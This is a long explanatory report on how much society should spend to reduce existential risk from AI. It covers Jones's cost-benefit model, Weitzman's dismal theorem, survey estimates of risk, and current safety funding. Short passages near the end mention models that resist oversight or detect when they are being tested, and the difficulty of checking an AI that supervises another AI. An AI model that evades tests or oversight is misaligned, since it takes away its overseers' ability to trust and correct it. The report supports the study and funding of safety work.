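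Other dangers can also strengthen the case for acting. In the two-catastrophe example, society would give up only 33% to prevent the first if the second did not exist. The threat of the second makes the future poorer, so whatever society can save in that future is worth more.

How much this matters for AI depends on how much is spent. A $100 billion programme is roughly a thousandth of world output, and funding it would hardly affect what the world could spend on pandemics. Jones considers spending several percent of GDP, and at that scale the dangers have to be assessed together. The same can be true of many small programmes combined.

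### The dismal theorem

Weitzman found a more basic difficulty, the "dismal theorem". It applies to risks with fat tails, where the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. For example, suppose that making a disaster ten times as harmful always makes it five times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much expected harm as the step before, and the total has no limit. If the larger disaster were instead twenty times less likely, each step would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

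Weitzman argued that nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme disasters. Allowing for this uncertainty produces a distribution with fat tails, even if the true one is a thin-tailed bell curve. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more the poorer people are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The value of the extra dollar then rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, so a small amount of consumption guaranteed in the future has infinite expected value today.

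Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption to keep the result finite, which avoids the conclusion that society should spend everything it has. He derived the minimum from the value that people put on survival. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. But the answer then depends heavily on a value that nobody knows, something like the value of civilisation.

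Some economists reply that the theorem matters little for policy. They say the first dollar that society saves for the future may have infinite value, but once society has saved enough, the next dollar has an ordinary value, so the best amount to save is finite. Millner objects that this assumes society can move wealth into the future with certainty. If spending only makes catastrophe less likely, its value can still be infinite. Using one well-known climate model's estimate of damage and a published distribution of warming, he calculates that the value is finite only if *η* is below 1.5, whereas economists often use 2 or more.

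Other critics deny that the tails are fat. Millner thinks an extended version of the theorem can meet this objection too. Weitzman argued that a physical limit on warming would not help much, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

Millner accepts the criticism of the assumption about poverty. If the welfare function does not make an extra dollar infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, the result is finite even with fat tails. It is still unclear how bad society should consider a catastrophe to be, and asking individuals may not settle the question. Millner shows that society's valuation can be infinite even when every individual's is finite, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

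Weitzman (2011) replied in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change* that other mathematical approaches could have led to similar conclusions. It is hard to dismiss his broader point that when the worst cases dominate the calculation, the result depends mainly on how the analyst treats them. Jones's estimates for AI are finite because the worst outcome in his model is death, to which he gives a finite value. The estimates rise and fall with that value.

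### What the right level is not

Spending on AI safety can exceed the socially right level. In the example, the world would be about $31 billion worse off spending $200 billion than $100 billion, even though the extra research would make everyone safer, because the same money could have paid for vaccines or schools.

The socially right level is also not a fixed share of research budgets, such as 10% of what companies spend on developing AI. That rule is easy to check, but it is not directly tied to the benefits of safety. If developers' budgets doubled because chips had become more expensive, the rule would double safety spending even though the risk had not changed.

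A vote could also give a very different answer, because it reflects how many countries want more spending but not how much they value it, which the Samuelson condition takes into account. Suppose the 23 countries in the example each pay 1/23 of the bill, and each government votes as its citizens wish. A small country would want to spend $23 billion in total, and the largest would want $920 billion. Twenty of the 23 countries are small, so the result would be $23 billion, less than a quarter of the right level. If the three large countries paid for everything, the small ones would vote for as much spending as possible.

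### When states hold different values

Martin and Pindyck regard the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion as choices for policymakers, with no single correct value for either. In a UN-style body, nearly 200 governments would make those choices, and they would not all choose the same values.

One solution is to let each government judge its own benefits by its own values. "Right" then means efficient, in the sense that no change in the total or in who pays could make one country better off in its own view without making another worse off. A government that cares little about future generations has a smaller *b* and pays a smaller Lindahl share. Governments do not have to agree about ethics, which is a great advantage in an international body. But this approach measures a country's concern by what it would pay, so the values of rich countries count for more.

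The alternative is to apply one set of values to everyone, for instance by counting every life equally. That may be fairer, but governments that reject those values have no reason to accept the resulting figure.

Governments may not have to agree on the right level before they act. In the example, it could be $51 billion, $100 billion or $180 billion, depending on the discount rate and the value placed on lives in poor countries. Governments that held any of these views could still agree that $30 billion was too little.

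## Estimates of how much should be spent

The most detailed estimate comes from the economist Charles Jones, who put the right amount to spend on mitigation at 1% of GDP a year or more, which is at least about $300 billion a year for the United States. Jones considered only existential risk, and by "mitigation" he meant anything that reduces it, which could include slowing AI down, so his figures are not budgets for research alone. According to *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, an article by a friend of his in the newsletter Platypus Economics, Jones made the estimate as a Stanford professor and has since gone on leave to work for the AI developer Anthropic.

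### Jones's model

Jones imagines one person who stands for everybody. She divides her income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*. At the end of a period lasting *T* years, an AI catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. Its probability is *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. She chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the welfare she gets from consuming *c* during the period, *V* is the welfare she can expect from the rest of her life if she survives, and *β* discounts *V* because it comes later. Each dollar of mitigation costs her a dollar of consumption, so she should stop when the two are worth the same:

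*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) *βV*

The left side is the value of her last dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from her last dollar of mitigation, multiplied by the value of the life she might lose. Since everyone in the model is identical and acts together, this is a version of the Samuelson condition.

Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk in this way:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀·exp(−*αNx*)

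*δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and *φ* is the share of it that spending can remove. The rest, (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀, remains however much people spend. *N* is the number of people, each of whom spends *x*, and *α* measures how effective their spending is. Because *α* is hard to picture, Jones sets it using *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on mitigation. *αN* is then −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*).

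In Jones's baseline case, the period lasts ten years, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, reducing the total from 1% to 0.75%. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Jones reduces this to about 120 times, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. The value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises, at a rate *θ* of 2 (the *η* of Weitzman's formula), and Jones gives no weight to future generations. He sets population and income to 1, so *x* is a share of GDP.

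Before solving the model, he makes a rough calculation. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the condition above becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones puts in what he considers low values:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

It could be right to spend about 1.8% of GDP on AI safety. This estimate assumes a value of 0.01, which is a guess that Jones defends only as plausible. A value of 0.001 would give 0.18%.

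### Results

With the baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%. Jones then changed the baseline values one at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (if 0.5%) | 23.2% (if 2%) |
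| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (if 20%) | 20.8% (if 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 7.2% (if 20%) | 12.5% (if 80%) |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8.3% (if $5 million) | 20.2% (if $15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (if 5) | 10.2% (if 20) |
| Future generations counted | None | | 29.5% (if one) |

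More effective spending can lower the best amount, as the third row shows, because less money then does most of the job.

Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, *ξ* from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he counted one future generation, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 15.0%. When he instead raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average was 20.7% and the best amount was zero in 12.8% of the runs.

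These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they do not show that large spending has a 65% chance of being right. A government also should not spend nothing just because the best amount is zero in a third of the runs. It has to choose one budget without knowing which run describes the real world, and the benefit of mitigation in the model is proportional to the risk, so it should budget for the average risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the average is 0.55% and the government should spend about 9% of GDP, even though the best amount at 0.1% would be zero.

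The right amount to spend was between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the model's runs. In the rest, it was either nothing or more than 1% of GDP.

### When the best amount is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar of mitigation costs more than it is worth. Setting *x* to zero in the condition for the best amount shows that this happens when

*αN* × *φδ*₀*βV*/*u*′(*y*) < 1

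The second factor is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. In the baseline it is half of 1% times 120, or 0.6. Jones approximates the first factor, *αN*, by *ξT*, which is 5. The product is 3, well above 1. Without the approximation, the product is about 4.2, so the first dollar spent brings benefits worth about $4.20.

With the other values at the baseline, the best amount to spend is therefore zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, when money can remove less than about 12% of it, or when a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable part. Smaller changes can have the same effect when combined. Halving the risk leaves the best amount at 8.3% of GDP, and cutting *ξ* from 50% to 20% leaves it at 7.2%, but doing both reduces it to zero.

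The recommended spending jumps from nothing to an enormous sum because of the shape of the risk function. In the baseline, after society has committed 1% of GDP a year, the next dollar still does 93% as much good as the first. Jones in effect assumes that $300 billion a year would hardly begin to use up the good projects. But research may well offer a few excellent projects and many mediocre ones. In that case, the first few billion dollars could be worth spending even where Jones's formula gives zero, and most of the money could be wasted where it gives 15.8%.

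### Covid and asteroids

Jones compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home and doing less business, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he suggests, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. He concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors found that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

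In his slides for a July 2025 conference, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned the comparison with Covid. Covid was clearly killing people, he pointed out, and the cost of fighting it was well defined. The AI risk is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also suggested a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That is close to Jones's 1%, but current spending on climate change is poor evidence of how much a country should spend on AI risk.

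In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier calculated the value of a life implied by the American budget for asteroid defence. She chose asteroids because a large one could also kill everybody. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had cut the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that comes to about $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model. If $0.75 million were the right value, the best amount of AI mitigation in his baseline would be zero.

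Chevalier does not conclude that lives are worth so little. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. She cites a poll in which 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, so the budget may not reflect what voters want. Her figure also depends on a guess that the programme halved the danger. The asteroid budget is better evidence of governments' willingness to pay than of the right amount to spend.

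Jones's model also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as the mass unemployment and concentration of power that Lashkari mentions. Including them would raise the optimal amount of spending if the same spending helped to prevent them.

### How large the risk is

Jones's baseline risk of 1% is well below the median of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that he cites. Raising his baseline risk to 5% would make the best amount to spend about a third of GDP. However, the figures measure different risks. Jones's 1% is the chance that everyone dies within about a decade, whereas researchers in a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley describe gave the chance that AI would ever cause extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power.

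Shulman and Thornley also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline. They warn that in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers. Lashkari adds that respondents may be overconfident, or may overrate dangers that come easily to mind. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who complained that the survey asks how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully.

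Other groups give similar estimates. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes this century was 6%. In the paper's own surveys, the median was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents. None of these people could check their estimates against past cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

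*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that it would, arguing in *i think we will be ok* that people have no reason to threaten an AI system that is valuable to them, so it would have no reason to kill them in self-defence. Neither objection affects the structure of Jones's model. Someone who accepts them can enter a lower risk, and below about 0.24% baseline optimal spending falls to zero. The objections also do not address the danger that people will use AI to kill.

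Lashkari raises a different problem, that nobody knows the odds. Economists call this ambiguity, to distinguish it from risk, where the odds are known. One rule for such cases is to choose the action with the best result under the worst plausible odds. If the risk could be anything up to 2%, a government following this rule would plan for 2% and spend 23.2% of GDP. But the government also does not know how well mitigation works. If it might not work at all, a government following the rule would plan for that and spend nothing. Aversion to ambiguity is therefore not necessarily a reason to spend more.

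### Learning, and the pace of AI

In Jones's model, society decides once and then spends the same share every year until the danger has passed. Lashkari sketches a version in which society decides again each year, using what it has learned. The prospect of learning can be a reason to start small, because early money may go towards dangers that turn out not to matter. But some spending, such as on tests of what new models can do, produces that learning, so it makes sense to fund it first. An international fund that could revise its budget would not have to commit to a share of GDP for ten years.

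Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead at the same pace however much society spends on mitigation. Lashkari doubts that mitigation and development can be separated, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Gans says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. If he is right, society would lose more from waiting for new medicines and economic growth than from spending money on research grants.

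Jones considered that cost in an earlier paper, which he summarises in his slides. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with one common attitude to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, though some of them would accept about 25% if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases. Slowing AI can therefore be much more expensive than research that makes it safer without slowing it.

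Two papers from 2026 model the choice between speed and safety directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers a developer that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, while its capability research continues as before. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures illustrate an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The paper also uses one developer's accounts to argue that taking the computing power from capability research may hurt customers less, even though better models would then arrive later.

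In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies race to build artificial general intelligence when the prize is large enough, even though they can expect to end up worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, which can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. A fund that paid developers to do safety research would have to make sure that they did not respond by moving their own money into the race.

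### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley consider whether a set of programmes to reduce the dangers of pandemics, nuclear war and AI is worth its cost. The programmes would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including about $300 billion for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

The earlier $646 billion is their cautious estimate of what the whole set of programmes would be worth to Americans if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend that reduction by imagining thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average, each valued at $7 million before discounting.

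Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, the US Department of Transportation's main figure, and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

They also claim that the case for more government spending does not depend on concern for the far future. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion on their cautious assumptions, would go to Americans who are already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost.

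The cost-benefit case gives less support to a very large AI budget. A set of programmes can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of them is useless, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the reduction in risk would come from AI safety. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI safety over a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, but it applies to spending of $1 billion a year, whereas Jones's 1% would be about $300 billion a year for the United States. Their calculation does not show whether the other $299 billion would be worth spending.

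### From the United States to the world

Jones's results are shares of GDP, calculated using the value of American lives. They apply to world GDP only if the value of a statistical life is the same multiple of income everywhere. If it is, a result of 1% of GDP would mean spending more than $1 trillion a year worldwide. In his slides, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". The same share of world GDP would be more than $300 billion.

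Chevalier's figures for Europe fit the assumption that the value placed on a life is proportional to income. European incomes are about half of American incomes, and studies value European lives at about half as much as American lives. Lashkari cites research with a wider range of results, in which a 10% rise in income raises the value of a life by 5% to 10%.

For example, suppose the average person in the world consumes a quarter as much as the average American. If the value of a life is proportional to income, her life is worth $2.5 million and the best amount to spend is still 15.8% of GDP. At the bottom of Lashkari's range, her life is worth $5 million, or 360 times her annual consumption. This multiple is twice as large as in the first case, which has the same effect as doubling the risk, so the best amount rises to 23.2% of world GDP.

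Jones's own equations imply the opposite. With *θ* at 2, the value of a life rises roughly with the square of income, so her life would be worth only about $625,000 and the best amount to spend would fall to 0.6% of GDP. The studies Lashkari cites give little support for such a steep relationship, but the example shows that the 15.8% figure cannot simply be applied to poorer countries.

The effectiveness of spending also has to be converted to a world scale. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If he means American GDP, spending a year of world GDP would remove about 94%, because world GDP is about four times as large. With lives still valued in proportion to income, the best amount to spend would then be 9.5% of world GDP. That is a smaller share than 15.8%, but more than twice as many dollars as 15.8% of American GDP, because the research would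 protect everyone.

### Other yardsticks

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The developer in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* initially devotes about an eleventh of its research computing power to safety. To reach a third, it would have to more than triple safety's share of all its computing power, from 5% to about 18%.

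This rule is hard to convert into a worldwide spending figure. In mid-2025, Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. By November 2026, the economist John FitzGerald estimated that investment at the current rate would total a quarter of American GDP over five or six years, or 4% to 5% a year. In *I've done some sums and concluded many AI investors could lose their shirts*, FitzGerald (2026) notes that much of this goes on imported chips and electrical equipment, whose prices have soared. Data centres also serve customers, so research budgets are smaller than these totals. Even if all of the investment counted as research, a third of it would have been about 0.3% of American GDP in 2025 and about 1.5% in 2026. Most of that increase would reflect the investment boom rather than a change in the danger.

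Another approach is to ask the public. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans what share of global income should go towards reducing the risk of human extinction from all causes. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world was already spending. However, a second group ranked extinction sixth out of eight social problems, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above transport and car crashes. The researchers also persuaded some people that extinction deserved top priority at a lower probability than they had first thought, but this did not change how those people wanted to divide resources between extinction and other problems.

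People also say they would give up large sums to address less frightening problems. Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?*, found that households in thirteen countries would on average give up 6% of their lifetime consumption to eliminate booms and recessions, much more than economists' usual estimates of the benefit. They would also give up about 5% to have inflation at the rate they wanted. People who answer each question separately may promise more than they would pay in total, so the 11% figure for extinction doesn't establish how much they would actually spend on it.

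Surveys are more useful for showing which direction people favour than how much to spend. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens generally put safety before innovation and preferred international to national approaches. That is encouraging for a UN-style body, but people who support international rules may not agree to pay for research.

Willingness to pay can also be estimated with a model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated the most that a planner acting for everyone would give up to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction, and found that it was at least 70% of consumption every year. The calculation assumes that paying would certainly remove the whole risk, so the result is not a recommended budget.

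### Which inputs economists have measured

Economists have carefully measured only one of the inputs that matter most in Jones's model, the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain that economists estimate it by comparing wages in dangerous and safer jobs, looking at what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or asking people directly. The US Department of Transportation uses a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Across that range, the best amount to spend in Jones's baseline runs from about 12% to 21% of GDP. But the measurements concern small risks to individuals and may be a poor guide to extinction.

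The estimates of the risk come from surveys and expert judgement, but Jones had no measurements of how much of the risk money can remove or how quickly spending would remove it. These two inputs can matter more than the value placed on a life. If spending a year's GDP would remove 5% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount to spend would be zero at any value of life in the Department's range. Jones told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", though he was sure that it was far above current spending. To narrow the estimates, researchers would have to find out what safety spending has achieved so far and what more of it could achieve.

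## What is spent now, and what more money could achieve

The most quoted figure for worldwide spending on AI safety research is about $100 million, for 2024. It covers grants and leaves out most spending by companies, governments and universities. Counting companies' computing power would probably bring the current total to billions of dollars a year.

### The $100 million estimate

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put spending in 2024 at "just over $100m". It compared this with Jones's estimates and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The post gave no source for the $100 million, but the figure probably comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post that reviewed the grants made in 2024 and arrived at $111.2 million.

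More than half of that, $63.6 million, came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $10 million, and OpenAI gave $9.9 million in one set of grants to outside researchers.

The author counted only research on the gravest risks from advanced AI, which excludes work on privacy or fairness. The count also leaves out safety teams inside companies and most university research. The author separately estimated that four developers spent a total of $32 million a year on their safety teams. This estimate multiplied the number of safety staff by their average pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs. For university research, the post cites a rough calculation that it contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism, the charitable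 movement behind most of the grants.

An earlier table in the comments under the post totaled $189 million for the same year. Nearly all of the difference comes from three entries. The table included $30 million for companies' teams, $20 million for a British government taskforce, and an assumed $30 million in spending by the Future of Life Institute, a charity, compared with $5 million in the later count. Some money also appears twice in such counts. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the NSF announced for 2023 and 2024.

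The $100 million is therefore a fair estimate of grants in 2024, but a poor one of everything the world spent on AI safety.

### Governments and shared funds

Governments' early budgets for their AI safety institutes varied widely. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the European think tank CFG, lists £100 million for the British institute, with funding secured until 2030. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found that the American institute had at most $10 million for the 2024–25 fiscal period, although the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with such an institute. These figures date from the institutes' first years, and current spending may be very different. They also cover more than research, since the British institute also tested models and organised international summits.

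Research councils' spending on AI safety is harder to count. In 2022 the main British funding agency announced £117 million to train doctoral students in AI. "Responsible and trustworthy" AI was one of many subjects, along with health, farming and defence, so estimates of safety spending depend heavily on how much of the grant is counted.

The closest thing to an international fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. By early 2026 the total had reached £27 million (more than $36.3 million, according to the trade publication GovConExec), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round attracted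 over 800 applications from 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants, which works out at about £450,000 each.

UK AISI expected to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer of 2026. According to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers planning several years of work could not have relied on the second round.

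### What companies spend

Anthropic has published enough for a rough estimate of its safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes figures from the documents the company filed before going public. Computing cost Anthropic $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its spending on computing served paying customers. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

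Anthropic also measured how it used its research computing from 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% went to safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. That share was worth about $240 million if research took 73% of the quarter's computing budget, or about $170 million if it took half. Either way, Anthropic seems to have spent more on computing for safety in three months than all the grant-makers in the 2024 count gave in a year.

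This estimate could be far off, because it applies one week's split of computing to a whole quarter, and Anthropic's labels for that week were approximate. It also leaves out salaries.

| What the count covers | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for research on the gravest risks | $111 million | 2024 |
| Safety teams at four developers, by staff and pay | $32 million a year | Estimate from before the 2026 boom |
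| British institute, all activities | £100 million | Early budget, secured until 2030 |
| American institute | At most $10 million | 2024–25 fiscal period |
| Alignment Project grants | £27 million | First round |
| Anthropic's computing for safety | About $170–240 million | Second quarter of 2026 |

At that rate, Anthropic spends $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year on computing for safety. If OpenAI and Google each spend about as much, which is a guess, the world total is perhaps $2 billion to $4 billion. FitzGerald's estimate puts American investment in AI at a rate of at least $1.2 trillion a year, so roughly 25 cents is spent on safety for every $100 invested. Jones's 1% of American GDP would be about 100 times the present total, compared with 3,000 times if only grants are counted.

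Companies' spending is also an imperfect substitute for public money, because they can keep their results secret.

### What researchers want funded

In May 2026 Singapore held a conference to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the Singapore Consensus. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The Singapore Consensus divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

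One priority is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and their users can remove many of the safeguards. The researchers want ways to keep dangerous material out of the training data, and to make a model forget it so that it is hard to teach again. They also want "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. For example, one group of novices might plan a laboratory task with a model's help and another group without it.

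Other priorities concern models that resist oversight. Researchers need tests that still work when a model can detect them, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

Some problems need wider use of existing methods more than new research. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, Bengio and colleagues say the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting developers to use common standards. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If a fund pays for a safeguard that could prevent 100 incidents a year, but only the developers responsible for 30 of them adopt it, the safeguard prevents at most 30.

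### Researchers

The Alignment Project rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. At the average grant size, funding those 41 would have cost about $25 million. Funding all of the roughly 800 applications would have cost about $480 million, but most of them did not reach the shortlist. Good projects are evidently going unfunded, though this one competition does not show that there are billions of dollars' worth of them.

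Coefficient Giving writes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically offer other donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones it makes for its main donor, partly because that donor is badly placed to support some organisations. The foundation was appealing for donors, and its estimate applies to a field much smaller than the one a large international fund would create.

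Training more researchers takes years. The British doctoral programme was meant to support at least 500 students for four years, at about $300,000 each. Students who start in 2027 will finish in 2031. Companies can act faster because they already employ people with the right skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the recorded work of the company's staff on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other research.

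An international fund has no staff to transfer. It could hire people away from companies, but if the number of able researchers hardly changes in the first year, much of the money will go to higher salaries.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents could reduce the need for people. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

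The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Safety researchers need such environments for their evaluations.

People also still supply most of the ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their part of the work on its two latest models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Even if agents did half of a researcher's work without supervision, she could at most double her output, because she would still have to do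 the other half herself.

The division of work between people and AI agents may change quickly. One OpenAI researcher told the company that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. If a fund trained thousands of students, agents might be able to do most of that work by 2031.

Agents also speed up capability research, so they may not help safety catch up. In the week Anthropic measured, safety received 12% of the research computing that agents directed, twice its share of all research computing. This may be because safety work is easier to delegate to agents, or because the largest training runs use much computing that agents do not direct, which would lower safety's share of the total.

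### Computing power

As agents do more of the work, researchers need more computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing power a day at list prices. By October, the figure for the median researcher was $2,400 a day. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, about the same as an average grant from the Alignment Project.

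The heaviest users need far more. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of the company's models a day, at list price. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reports that the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. One researcher using $23,000 a day would use up the full £5 million in about 290 days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but outside researchers may not get a discount.

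When OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its members. A safety team without agents would therefore be at a serious disadvantage.

Some safety work, such as mathematical theory, still needs little computing, and much interpretability research can start with small models. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing than training the largest models. A fund could support many projects like these cheaply, but it would need far more money to repeat the experiments that companies run on their best models.

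### Closed models

Money does not guarantee access to a closed model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about the risk, but other researchers cannot fully check them.

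AI companies are offering outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see what its own risk assessors see. UK AISI says it has priority access to leading models. An international fund could ask for similar terms, but a grant would not give it the legal power to insist on them.

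A fund could still remove one reason companies refuse outside testing, which is their fear that outsiders will leak their secrets. Bengio and colleagues want research on secure ways to evaluate models. If a fund paid for computers on which outsiders could test a model without being able to copy it, companies would risk less by agreeing.

### Problems nobody knows how to solve

For some problems, researchers do not know which approach will work. For example, if one AI system supervises another and both are more capable than the people in charge, it is unclear how those people could tell whether the supervisor was doing its job. A fund can pay for research on such problems, but this does not guarantee a solution.

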